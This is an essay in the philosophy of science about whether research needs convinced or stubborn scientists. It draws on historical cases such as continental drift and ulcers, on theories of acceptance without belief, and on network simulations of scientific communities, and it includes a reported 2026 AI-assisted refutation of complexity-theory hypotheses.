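In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines of Africa and South America and the similar rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. But nobody knew of a force that could move a continent, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak. Most geologists rejected the theory for half a century, then accepted a version of it within a few years in the late 1960s.

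The philosopher Miriam Solomon examined this episode in *Scientific Rationality and Human Reasoning* (1992) and *Social Empiricism* (2001), drawing on the work of historians. She found that geologists' opinions depended heavily on where they worked and what they specialised in. Those who worked in the southern hemisphere, such as Alexander du Toit in South Africa, had seen the matching rocks themselves and were more likely to favour drift. In the 1950s, specialists who used old rocks to trace the past direction of the Earth's magnetic field accepted drift before most of their colleagues. Solomon attributes this to people's ordinary biases towards vivid or memorable evidence and towards beliefs they already hold. She thinks these biases helped geology by keeping people at work on both theories, and that philosophers should assess the rationality of the community rather than that of each geologist.

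This gives the argument some support, since Wegener and du Toit were convinced long before most of their colleagues and did much of the early work. But they were not necessarily more confident than their own evidence justified. Part of the disagreement arose because du Toit had seen more of the relevant rocks than a geologist in Chicago had.

The evidence that did most to settle the question of continental drift came largely from people who were not convinced of it. When molten rock cools, it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which has reversed many times. If the sea floor spreads outwards from a ridge, the rocks on each side should carry the same sequence of reversals. In 1966 researchers at the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York found a nearly perfect match in measurements from the South Pacific. Maurice Ewing, who ran Lamont, did not believe in drift, and some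 of his magnetism specialists had been arguing against sea-floor spreading. They had collected the data to map the sea floor, whatever its explanation turned out to be.

Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 of the scientists who studied the moon rocks, in four rounds between the Apollo 11 and Apollo 16 missions, and published the results in *The Subjective Side of Science* (1974). All of them thought it naive to picture scientists as emotionally disinterested observers. When he asked which of their colleagues were most attached to their own hypotheses about the moon, the three they named most often were also among those they judged the most outstanding. Many thought that commitment did some good, because people who cared about an idea would push it far enough for others to see what merit it had.

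Mitroff's study is good evidence that eminent scientists can be stubborn, but weaker evidence that stubbornness helped them. Someone who keeps defending a bold hypothesis becomes well known, and colleagues may mistake that fame for importance. All 42 scientists had won a share of the lunar rocks to study, so researchers who were equally attached to hopeless ideas were less likely to be in the sample. Histories of chemistry are similarly less likely to include the forgotten counterparts of Prout's followers. And because Mitroff relied on colleagues' impressions of how attached each scientist was to a hypothesis, he could not tell those who were nearly certain of it from those who had simply chosen to defend it.

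### Working on a long shot

Suppose someone in the mouse laboratory suggests that the drug lengthens the mice's lives by killing a microscopic gut parasite. Nobody has found such a parasite in the cages. The drug also seemed to help six mice raised germ-free, though this may have been chance. Tom gives the parasite explanation a credence of 0.05. Philosophers have described several attitudes he could take that might keep him working on it for years.

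Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), separated accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it. He thought scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems while leaving the fewest serious ones. But he held that it is always rational to pursue an approach that is making faster progress than its rivals, even if it has solved less overall. Suppose the drug explanation, with its usual account of the mechanism, has solved 12 problems in ten years but only one in the past two, while the parasite explanation has solved 3, all in the past year. Laudan would tell Tom to accept the drug explanation and work on the parasite explanation. But a theory nobody has worked on has made no progress, so the rule cannot justify the first year of work on it.

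Expected value can justify pursuing a hypothesis that a researcher thinks is probably false. Suppose Tom now gives the drug explanation a credence of 0.3, appetite 0.65 and the parasite 0.05. Success is still worth 100 units with the drug explanation and 20 with appetite, but it would be worth 1,000 with the parasite because it would also reveal a new disease. The expected values of the three projects are then 30, 13 and 50 units, so Tom should investigate the parasite even though he is 95 per cent confident that it is not there.

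For van Fraassen, "acceptance of a theory involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate", by which he means right about everything observable with the unaided senses. A microscopic parasite would not be observable in this sense, so Tom could accept the explanation while remaining neutral about whether the parasite exists. But he would have to believe that the explanation is right about how long every mouse will live, including germ-free mice, and he has no grounds for that yet. Van Fraassen's acceptance suits an established theory whose unobservable mechanisms one distrusts, but not an explanation that is unlikely to be true.

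Cohen's acceptance, Nkechi's attitude when she planned her doses, requires less. Dellsén, in *Reconstructed Empiricism*, contrasts it with belief in a claim p, which Cohen defines as a disposition "normally to feel it true that p and false that not-p". He imagines a religious biologist, Alyssa, who uses natural selection in all her explanations and predictions but cannot bring herself to believe any part of it. She accepts the theory in Cohen's sense but not in van Fraassen's. Tom can do the same. On weekdays he treats the parasite as given when he decides which tissues to examine.

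Some philosophers deny that this distinction is real. They argue that if believing a theory is just being disposed to act as if it were true, a person who relies on it in all her scientific work believes it. Dellsén's main answer is that the two attitudes lead to different behaviour outside science. A practical test for Tom would be whether he would give the drug to his own dog for worms.

Mosterín (2002), in *Acceptance without Belief*, gives the example of a company planning a toll bridge. The engineer assumes heavier traffic than anyone expects, so that the bridge will not collapse, and the financial manager assumes lighter traffic than anyone expects, so that the company will not go bankrupt. One person could do both jobs and accept both assumptions without believing either. Mosterín adds that a scientist can accept the opposite of what she believes in order to test it, and may change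 her mind if it makes good predictions. A researcher who doubts a hypothesis can therefore still do the work on it that a believer would do.

The last attitude, Fleisher's endorsement, is the closest to what Mitroff's interviewees described. Someone who endorses a claim is disposed to assert it in her field or show commitment to it in some other way. She thinks she is obliged to defend it, reasons from it, and shapes her research partly around it. She need not believe it, but it must be a live option for her, so she cannot endorse something she knows to be false. Her reasons for endorsing it may include that the field benefits from having someone work on it. Tom could therefore argue for the parasite hypothesis at a conference because nobody else is.

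These definitions show that the work does not logically require conviction, but not that people will do it without conviction. Jones's biochemists seemed to believe their theories, and Kuhn could say that Tom will give up after the third failed experiment unless he believes. One reply is that people often spend years on projects that will probably fail. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials are never approved, and their developers know this.

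People who develop drugs usually draw a salary whether or not the drug works, and their company can spread its risk across many projects. But an academic scientist who tries ten independent long-shot theories in her career, each with a 0.05 chance of success, has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, of never succeeding. If universities promote only those who succeed, a researcher who judges her chances accurately has good reason to avoid such theories, and the people left working on them will mostly be those who overestimate their chances. Conviction then makes up for a bad system of rewards, and it would be less necessary if funders paid for careful work on long shots whatever the outcome.

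### Publishing what one does not believe

Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright (2021), in *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by their Authors*, argue that Tom may publish the conclusion that the drug works by killing a parasite even if he doesn't believe it. Philosophers often hold that people should assert only what is true, what they are justified in believing, or at least what they believe. Dang and Bright argue that successful science has broken these rules and needs to. A field learns when people put forward conclusions early for others to attack or build on. If researchers waited until they believed their conclusions, many useful ideas would appear late or never.

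Their main historical case is William Henry Bragg. In articles published in 1907 and 1908, he argued that X-rays and gamma rays consist of neutral particles of matter, and wrote that they were "almost surely" material. His letters from around that time suggest that he thought this was only the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more".

In *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, Buckwalter (2023) defends the opposite rule for papers that report attempts to find the truth. He holds that authors should generally believe their central claims and what they report about their evidence and methods. He sees Bragg's letter as a sign that Bragg recognised this rule, and notes that Bragg hedged his claims in at least some of his papers. Buckwalter also thinks the rule forbids less than its critics suppose. An author may publish a good reply to an objection against a theory she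 rejects, as long as she does not present the reply as showing that the theory is true. Tom could likewise write that a parasite would explain the results and that nobody has yet looked for one properly.

One of Buckwalter's other arguments for the rule is that beliefs respond to evidence in a way that curiosity and strategy do not, so an author's belief in a claim is always at least slight evidence for it. This argument has some force because authors know things they leave out of their papers, such as failed experiments. Buckwalter also argues that readers need to trust authors, and that this trust would collapse if journals tolerated hoaxes. But readers mostly need to trust what authors write about their data and methods. Critics of the rule can forbid faked data and insincere reports without requiring authors to believe their conclusions.

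Readers lose information when they cannot tell long shots from beliefs. Suppose a journal receives 50 papers whose authors believe their conclusions, 80 per cent of which are true, and 50 papers that put forward long shots, 10 per cent of which are true.

| Policy | Papers published | What readers can infer about a conclusion | True conclusions in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish both kinds, all stated flatly | 100 | 45 per cent likely to be true | 45 |
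| Publish only what authors believe | 50 | 80 per cent likely to be true | 40 |
| Publish both kinds, marking the long shots | 100 | 80 or 10 per cent, depending on the mark | 45 |

Telling readers which conclusions are long shots is best for them, and it is close to what Buckwalter recommends. Dang and Bright's strongest reply would be that an idea labelled a long shot gets less attention, and that some ideas need a confident champion before anyone will test them. That may be true in some fields. An unhedged conclusion misleads few specialists if they all know it may be only a proposal, but a journalist or a patient reading Tom's paper would not know this.

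Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can explain things by a theory she does not believe. Gregory Dawes (2013) argued that scientists ought to accept the best available explanation without believing it, because the true explanation may be one that nobody has thought of yet. He defines accepting a claim as using it as a premise "in any domain to which it might apply, with the goal of attaining knowledge". This is more demanding than Cohen's notion of acceptance, which a person can confine to one context.

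Park (2015) raises three objections in *Accepting Our Best Scientific Theories*. First, knowing something requires believing it, so people who only accept their theories can never have the knowledge that Dawes wants. Second, if Einstein told critics that he did not believe space-time is curved near the sun, they would ask why they should take his prediction about starlight seriously. Third, Park thinks it is unethical to explain something with a theory one does not believe.

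The objection about knowledge is right about the moment of acceptance, but a person may accept a claim now so that she or someone else can know it later. The objection about prediction rests on confusing believing a prediction with testing it. Eddington could photograph the eclipse whatever Einstein believed, though a theorist's doubts might well make it harder to raise money for the expedition. Park's third objection is the best. If Tom tells a visitor that the mice live longer because the drug kills a parasite, he is asserting that there is a parasite, though he thinks there almost certainly isn't. He can avoid this by saying only that a parasite would explain the result. Physicists who explain the tides with Newton's theory are in a better position. They know the theory is inexact but believe it is approximately true, and Park would accept that as belief enough.

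### Building on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists have long published theorems that explicitly assume unproven claims, and in October 2026 some of the most important of those claims turned out to be false. The false claims concern a puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether n switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and requires at least one of the three to be in its named position. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra switch doubles the work.

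In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some number c greater than 0, every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. A stronger version (SETH) concerns rules that name more than three switches and implies that, as the rules get longer, no method does substantially better than trying every setting.

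Researchers used these hypotheses to show that other problems are hard. Williams, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a set of slides for a talk, explains one such proof about pairs of vectors, which are lists of 0s and 1s. Two vectors are orthogonal if they never both have a 1 in the same place. The proof goes as follows:

1. Divide the n switches into two halves. Each half has 2^(n/2) possible settings.
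2. For each setting of a half, write a vector with one entry per rule. The entry is 0 if this setting already satisfies the rule and 1 if it does not.
3. A setting of the first half and a setting of the second half together satisfy every rule exactly when their vectors are orthogonal.
4. So anyone who can quickly find an orthogonal pair, one from each list, can quickly solve the puzzle.

With 40 switches, each list has 2²⁰ vectors, about a million, and comparing all the pairs takes 2⁴⁰ steps, which is no better than trying every setting. In general, comparing all the pairs takes about N² steps for lists of N vectors. A method that took N^1.8 steps would solve the puzzle in about 2³⁶ steps, sixteen times fewer, and the saving would grow with n. Such a method would refute SETH if it worked however long the rules were. So if SETH is true, nobody can find orthogonal pairs much faster than by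 comparing all of them.

Complexity theorists accepted the hypotheses in Cohen's sense, as premises for a particular kind of work. Their theorems had the form "if SETH is true, this problem is hard". An author could fully believe such a theorem while doubting SETH, and so satisfy Buckwalter's norm too. The work was also worth doing for people who were neutral about the hypotheses. According to the abstract of *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, an Institute for Advanced Study talk on the two hypotheses, both have many consequences whether they are true or false.

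People's beliefs varied more. Boaz Barak's *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012) begins its case for taking a view on unproved claims with P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Barak thought that refusing to take any view without a proof would be "too much skepticism in science", because it meant throwing away other evidence. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow was more careful about the stronger assumptions. He wrote that the field could not be completely confident of SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

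Ryan Williams said in his slides that he thought SETH was false, and that this was a minority opinion. He joked that nobody would prove him wrong in his lifetime, since proving SETH would also prove that P ≠ NP. In 2018 he published a list of estimated likelihoods for open problems. Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018) that Williams gave P = NP a 20 per cent chance, which Fortnow considered nearly 20 points too high. Williams cautioned, in a passage quoted in a Stack Exchange answer, that his numbers were "nothing too rigorous" and that the comparisons between problems mattered more. Jeffrey would have approved of publishing the probabilities, though the gap between Williams's estimate and Fortnow's shows how little their shared evidence determined the numbers.

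In October 2026 OpenAI released a method, found by its AI, that refutes both hypotheses. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Anthropic then released its own paper, and other researchers posted simpler proofs. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed ETH, agreed to study the refutation with Williams. The new method's running time is about 2^(n × log log n / √(log n)), up to a constant factor in the exponent. As n grows, the fraction multiplying n shrinks towards 0, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0.

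It shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant factor is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent looks like this:

| Number of switches | Exponent as a fraction of n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1 |
| 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) | 0.5 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) | 0.31 |

Earlier methods for 3-SAT took about 2^(0.39n) steps. On these assumptions, the new method is faster only with more than 10¹⁶⁰ switches. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever beat those people use in practice.

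The theorems all remain true. A much faster way to find orthogonal pairs would still refute SETH, but since SETH is false, this is no longer a reason to think that no such method exists. The field has lost its grounds for believing many hardness results, without learning that any particular one is false. Fortnow points out that the refutation doesn't affect some famous problems. The best methods for finding the shortest tour of n cities still take about 2ⁿ steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT requires too many switches.

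People who had gone further and concluded that the problems were hard lost more. In 2016 Fortnow was already discussing a complaint by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi that press coverage oversold such results. One example was the claim that nobody could improve on the standard method for counting the edits needed to turn one text into another. Researchers had shown this only on the assumption that SETH was true. By leaving out that condition, the coverage presented an accepted premise as fact.

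In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch describes a loss of belief and prints notes he had written two years earlier. He had called ETH widely believed because many people had failed to find a fast method and because, in his opinion, there wasn't one. For P ≠ NP he had a further reason, that a fast method for one problem would give fast methods for thousands of others. He had no such theorem for ETH and doubted that there could be one. So by his own account the evidence was weaker for ETH than for P ≠ NP, though he believed both.

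Two other widely used assumptions were disproved at about the same time. One was that no method could solve 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, in substantially fewer than n² steps. The other was that no method could solve APSP, the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points, in substantially fewer than n³ steps. Anthropic's methods take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, respectively.

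Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022), in *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, named SETH and the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses as the three main hypotheses of their area. Some results assumed only that at least one of the three was true, which they described as very believable. If each had a credence of 0.9 and they were independent, the probability that all three were false would be 0.001. But the main evidence for each was that many clever people had failed to find a faster method. If all the doubt about each came from the worry that such people might all miss the same kind of idea, that probability would be 0.1. Chan and colleagues also used weaker assumptions, such as versions of 3SUM and APSP in which the numbers need not be whole. These can be true even if the whole-number versions are false.

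Not every unproved assumption failed. Researchers had also built on the unique games conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a proof of it among the results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Gasarch noted that this made him right about one of his four favourite assumptions. He suggested replacing ETH with the weaker claim that, for some c between 0 and 1, no method solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^c) steps. He also pointed out that dozens of problems had been shown to be exactly as hard as 3SUM or APSP, so the theorems that once suggested they were all hard now supply faster methods for all of them.

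Conviction helped one researcher, Williams, even though his several attacks on SETH all failed. In 2003 an idea meant for SAT gave him a faster way to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In 2010 another such idea gave him a method for analysing a class of simple circuits, which he used the next day to solve a notorious open problem. A third led in 2013 to a faster method for finding shortest routes, which people had sought for forty years. He wrote that his belief that SETH was false had led him to many ideas he would "have never found otherwise". This is the best evidence in the case that the work needs convinced people, though he might have made the same attempts with a credence of only 0.2 that SETH was false, since refuting it would have been a major result.

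The eventual refutation did not need such a person. Fortnow noted that OpenAI's AI had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems given to it before the release on 6 October. Someone who can try hundreds of problems at once does not have to be convinced about any of them, just as a drug company does not have to be convinced about each compound. In mathematics, this weakens the premise that a long shot takes years of somebody's life. It weakens that premise less for Tom, who has to wait two or three years for his mice to die.

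## What models show about stubborn researchers

Each researcher can test only a few explanations in a career, and a field learns only about the explanations that someone chooses to work on. Philosophers have used computer simulations to ask whether a field does better if some of its members are stubborn. Unlike historians, they can rerun the same field thousands of times and vary only how easily its researchers change their minds.

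### Two methods and an unlucky start

Most of these simulations use a problem that statisticians call a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal applied it to groups in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later used it to study science. In the version he published in 2010, there are two methods, say two treatments for a disease, and nobody knows how often either one works. Each round has four steps:

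1. Each researcher picks the method that she thinks has the higher success rate.
2. She tries it 1,000 times and counts the successes.
3. She shares the count with the colleagues she is connected to.
4. Everyone updates by Bayes' rule on her own count and the counts she has received.

A researcher's opinion of a method consists of two numbers, α for successes and β for failures, and her estimate of its success rate is α/(α + β). Each number starts at a random value between 0 and 4, as if she had already seen a handful of trials. When she learns of s successes in n trials, she adds s to α and n − s to β.

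Zollman gave the better method a success rate of 0.5 and the worse one 0.499. In 1,000 trials, the better method produces one extra success on average, but luck typically moves each count by about 16. After that many trials of each, the worse method comes out ahead about 47 per cent of the time.

Suppose six researchers sit in a ring, with the sixth next to the first, and get these results in the first round:

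| Researcher | Method tried | Successes in 1,000 | Next choice if all share | Next choice if each sees only her two neighbours' counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better | 505 | Worse | Better |
| 2 | Worse | 500 | Worse | Worse |
| 3 | Better | 480 | Worse | Worse |
| 4 | Worse | 517 | Worse | Worse |
| 5 | Better | 485 | Worse | Worse |
| 6 | Worse | 498 | Worse | Worse |

If everyone shares results, all six researchers see 1,470 successes in 3,000 trials of the better method, a rate of 0.490, and a rate of 0.505 for the worse one. (Their starting opinions count for at most eight trials, so they can be ignored here.) The better method does this badly about one time in seven. All six then use the worse method, and as results accumulate, their estimate of it falls to about 0.499. That is still above 0.490, so nobody tests the better method again and their underestimate of it is never corrected.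 An overestimate would be corrected, because they would keep testing the method.

If each researcher sees only her neighbours' counts, the first one compares her own 0.505 with 0.499 and keeps testing the better method. Her later results may win back her neighbours, who may then win back their other neighbours.

### Two ways to slow a group down

Zollman compared a ring, a wheel (a ring with one extra person in the middle who is connected to everyone) and a complete network, in which everyone is connected to everyone else. After 10,000 rounds, groups in a ring had agreed on the better method most often, followed by those in a wheel and then those in a complete network. He also tried every possible network of up to six people, and those with more connections did worse on average. However, groups with fewer connections took longer to agree.

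He then made the researchers more stubborn by letting α and β start as high as several thousand. Suppose one researcher starts with both at 2 and another with both at 3,500, so each estimates a success rate of 0.5. If they learn of 450 successes in 1,000 trials, the first lowers her estimate to 0.450 and the second only to 0.494, because the second treats her starting opinion as if it rested on 7,000 earlier trials.

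With such extreme starting beliefs, the complete network did much better than before and overtook the ring. No early run of bad luck could persuade everyone to drop a method, and since everyone received all the data, they eventually agreed. Rings of stubborn people did badly because they needed a lot of data and received little. Many of them still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure. Either sparse communication or extreme beliefs made a group more reliable, but the two together did worse than either alone. Zollman concluded that a group needs "transient diversity", meaning its members should test different methods long enough to judge them fairly, and then stop.

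This gives some support to Popper's remark about a limited amount of dogmatism. But Zollman's stubborn researchers update on every result they see, and enough data will always change their minds. The people in his sparse networks disagree without being stubborn, because they have seen different evidence, as du Toit and the Chicago geologists had.

### The ulcer case

Zollman's historical example was peptic ulcers. Since the nineteenth century, some doctors had blamed bacteria and others stomach acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people, but his staining method was unsuited to finding the kind involved. On Zollman's account, this widely read study led nearly everyone to abandon the bacterial explanation, and for about 30 years doctors mostly treated ulcers by reducing acid. Then Robin Warren saw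 bacteria in a human stomach, and Barry Marshall, frustrated that few people believed them, drank a solution of the bacteria and became ill. Warren and Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Zollman suggested that researchers might have learned the truth about ulcers sooner if fewer of them had read Palmer's study, or if more of them had been too stubborn to believe it. He added that if both had been true, they might still disagree.

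Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested this story by using software to analyse English-language papers on ulcers from the decade before Palmer's article. They found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial explanation. Others had been unable to replicate early findings that particular bacteria caused ulcers, and cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion seemed to work as a treatment. Doctors were also considering stress and other possible causes, often in combination, so they were not choosing between two explanations. Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case does not show the harm of sharing too much information, and doubt that historians will easily find one that does.

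This is a serious problem for Zollman's use of the case, and a detail in his own account also counts against it. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but could not get his results published. He was testing the neglected method, and his colleagues would have benefited from hearing more about it. The case still illustrates how neglect can sustain itself, since hardly anyone followed up when two researchers reported spiral bacteria in ulcer patients before Palmer's study.

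### Only on hard problems

Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with different settings, mostly in a simpler version where everyone already knows how often the worse method works. They ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the better method's success rate was 0.51 instead of 0.501, and it disappeared at 0.525.

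The larger the difference between two methods, the less likely it is that the worse one will look better by chance. Suppose ten researchers divide evenly between two methods whose success rates they don't know, and pool their results, which gives them 5,000 trials of each. If the rates are 0.501 and 0.5, the worse method will look better about 46 per cent of the time. If they are 0.525 and 0.5, this will happen less than 1 per cent of the time, so a sparse network can prevent hardly any mistakes.

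Larger groups also needed less protection. With 100 researchers and a rate of 0.501, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Anyone who has to treat patients in the meantime would probably prefer the complete network.

Limiting communication among researchers helps mainly when there are few of them, each collects little data, and the methods they are comparing are nearly equally effective. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. They suggest that such a field could instead demand more evidence before dropping a theory, or rely on members who keep testing unpromising ones out of stubbornness or curiosity. Either way, everyone could still see all the results.

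### Refusing surprising results

Zollman's stubborn researchers never ignore evidence, but real people sometimes do. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2024) describes simulations that add this tendency to the bandit model.

When a colleague reports a count, the researcher works out λ, the probability that her current beliefs give to exactly that count. She then takes the report into account with probability

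p = λᵗ,

where t measures her intolerance. If t is 0, then p is 1 and she accepts everything. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the report with a probability of 0.56 when t is 0.25, 0.32 when t is 0.5, and 0.18 when t is 0.75. She always accepts her own results.

In practice λ is much smaller than 0.1, because 1,000 trials can produce 1,001 different counts. Take someone who has seen so many trials that she is practically sure a method works half the time:

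| Reported successes in 1,000 | λ | Accepts if t = 0.25 | Accepts if t = 0.5 | Accepts if t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 480 | 0.011 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 460 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.006 |

A researcher in Gabriel and O'Connor's model is much less likely to accept surprising reports. But when t is 0.5, she also ignores 84 per cent of reports of exactly 500 successes, the count she most expects. Some of the effect of this rule may therefore come from seeing less data of every kind, as in Zollman's ring. Gabriel and O'Connor got similar results with a cruder version, in which a researcher considers only which method a report favours and is more likely to accept the report if she already thinks that method is better.

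The more intolerant the researchers were, the more often their groups agreed on the better method. This held for groups of 3 to 11 people, with 1,000 simulated groups for each setting. Intolerance also slowed agreement. Every group had reached agreement after 10,000 rounds when t was 0, but a few still hadn't after 30,000 rounds when t was 0.75. As with sparse networks, the benefit depended on the problem being hard. When the success rates were 0.5 and 0.475, nearly every group found the better method without any bias.

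In their 2024 paper, Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a rule that discards a report whenever λ falls below a fixed cut-off. Some groups then split permanently into two camps, each of which found the other's results too improbable to consider. With a stricter cut-off, more groups split and fewer researchers ended up with the right answer, although a very mild cut-off sometimes helped slightly. Accepting improbable reports even rarely, rather than never, makes an important difference. With t at 0.75, the researcher in the table accepts a report of 460 successes only about once in 170 times, but over thousands of rounds this is enough to change her mind.

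Good's theorem still applies to each individual researcher, who should expect to choose at least as well by accepting free results as by refusing them. The group gains because a stubborn researcher keeps testing a method that everyone else might have dropped, and the others learn from her data. So irrational individuals may form a more reliable group, as the independence thesis allows. Her colleagues would gain just as much if she had a good reason to keep testing the method.

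### Splitting the difference

Researchers can also be stubborn in response to each other's opinions. Suppose Joost and Ruth have studied the same records and are equally good at assessing them, so epistemologists call them peers. He has a credence of 0.9 in the drug explanation and she has 0.5. According to conciliationism, each should move towards the other when they learn that they disagree, perhaps to 0.7. At least one of them has misjudged the evidence, and neither has any reason to think it was the other.

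Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, note that conciliationism is a prominent view among epistemologists, while philosophers of science often defend holding firm because it keeps a field from settling too early on a false theory. They suggest that both sides have a point. If two friends disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover, and will learn nothing more about it, they should usually conciliate. But if two teams disagree about what causes a rare disease, it may be better for each to pursue its own idea until more evidence comes in.

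In 2010, Igor Douven simulated steadfast and conciliatory agents who estimate a number from noisy signals. The steadfast agents gave half the weight to their own previous estimate and half to the latest signal. The conciliatory agents gave a weight of 0.9 to the average of their own and similar estimates, and only 0.1 to the signal. The steadfast agents got fairly close to the truth quickly, while the conciliatory ones took longer but ended up closer.

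In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues object that nothing in the debate about peers justifies these particular weights, which largely determine the result. Someone who gives each new signal half the weight will on average halve her error every round, but noise in the latest signal will keep distorting her estimate. Someone who gives it a tenth of the weight needs about seven rounds to halve her error, but the noise affects her estimate much less. The weights would have these effects even if neither researcher had colleagues.

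They also object that Douven's agents all gather evidence in the same way, whatever they believe. Their own bandit model separates what researchers believe after a disagreement from which method they test. The two methods have success rates of 0.501 and 0.500, and everybody shares all the data. Groups have 3 to 12 members, and each setting has 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds. Steadfast researchers update on all the data but ignore their colleagues' opinions. Conciliatory researchers also average their estimates with everyone else's after each round. In another version, they keep their estimates but become less sure of them, so the next batch of data changes those estimates more.

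When all the researchers tested whichever method they thought better, the conciliatory groups reached the right answer significantly less often than the steadfast ones. Researchers who average their estimates every round always agree, so they all test the same method, and a run of bad luck can make them all drop the better one. Researchers who kept their estimates but became less sure of them also did worse, because they all followed the latest data too readily.

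Justin and colleagues then gave every researcher a 0.005 probability of trying the method she thought worse in each round. This removed the difference in performance between steadfast and conciliatory groups. Although each researcher rarely tried that method, a group of ten would run roughly 500 such tests over 10,000 rounds, or half a million trials of a method it would otherwise have neglected.

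In a third arrangement, researchers switched only after the other method had looked better for ten rounds. Steadfast and conciliatory groups both did better than when everyone simply tested her favourite, though steadfast groups still did better than conciliatory ones. When researchers waited 50 rounds, steadfast groups of ten reached the right answer in 95.7 per cent of runs and conciliatory groups in 93.1 per cent, and the gap shrank further with longer waits.

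These results support a distinction between what researchers believe and how they inquire, which is easy to overlook when praising stubbornness. The philosophers Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt, for instance, argued from a dispute about the fossil species *Homo floresiensis* that scientists who hold firm are more likely to uncover new evidence. Justin and colleagues reply that uncovering evidence depends on how scientists inquire, not on what they believe. A researcher can become less confident because a peer disagrees and still continue her experiments, as Fleisher's endorsement allows. The two teams studying the rare disease could likewise move their credences closer together and keep testing different ideas.

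"Steadfast" also has a narrow meaning in this model. These researchers ignore opinions but never evidence, and since they have all seen the same data, they hold on only to their starting beliefs. The model therefore doesn't support someone like Ruth, who stayed at one half after a result that should have moved her.

### Variety without stubbornness

If a group mainly needs someone to keep testing each plausible method, stubbornness is only one way to ensure that. The philosopher Carlos Santana argued in 2021 that at least some of the benefits of stubbornness are available with fewer drawbacks. For example, scientists tend to know the work in their own part of a field better than the rest, which already sustains some disagreement.

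Santana also simulated researchers he called mules, who deliberately favour theories that few others are working on. A mule might choose a neglected theory with a credence of 0.3 over a popular one with a credence of 0.5. But she will leave it if the evidence turns against it or too many people join her, so even this useful kind of stubbornness requires a willingness to change one's mind.

He was concerned that stubborn scientists may damage public trust by opposing a consensus. A stubborn scientist could limit this damage by saying in her papers that her theory is a long shot, as Tom could in his, and the group would still get her data.

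In a 2023 paper, Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor compared ways of keeping a field varied. They rejected slowing communication, thought encouraging stubbornness or confirmation bias was too risky, and preferred to leave the job to funders. A gambler choosing between two slot machines can do well by usually playing the one that looks better and occasionally trying the other. A funder could do something similar for a whole field by giving most of its money to the promising theories and a small share to the rest. All the researchers could then read every result and update their beliefs rationally.

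Wu and O'Connor acknowledge several difficulties. People who work on unpromising theories risk their careers, so a funder might have to compensate them, as it might with Tom's long shots. It may also be unclear which theories are promising. Where experts disagree, Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders could choose among the reasonable proposals by lottery. Some fields have many funders with little reason to coordinate, and businesses pay for 72 per cent of research and development in the United States. In medicine, a doctor should not give patients a treatment that she believes is worse, but if doctors honestly disagree, a funder can pay each of them to test the treatment she prefers.

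Where a funder has enough influence, this seems a better solution than stubbornness. The funder can decide how much variety to pay for and stop paying when the question is settled, whereas nobody can adjust how stubborn a colleague is. But somebody at the funder must still be willing to spend money on an idea that most referees think is wrong.

### How far the models reach

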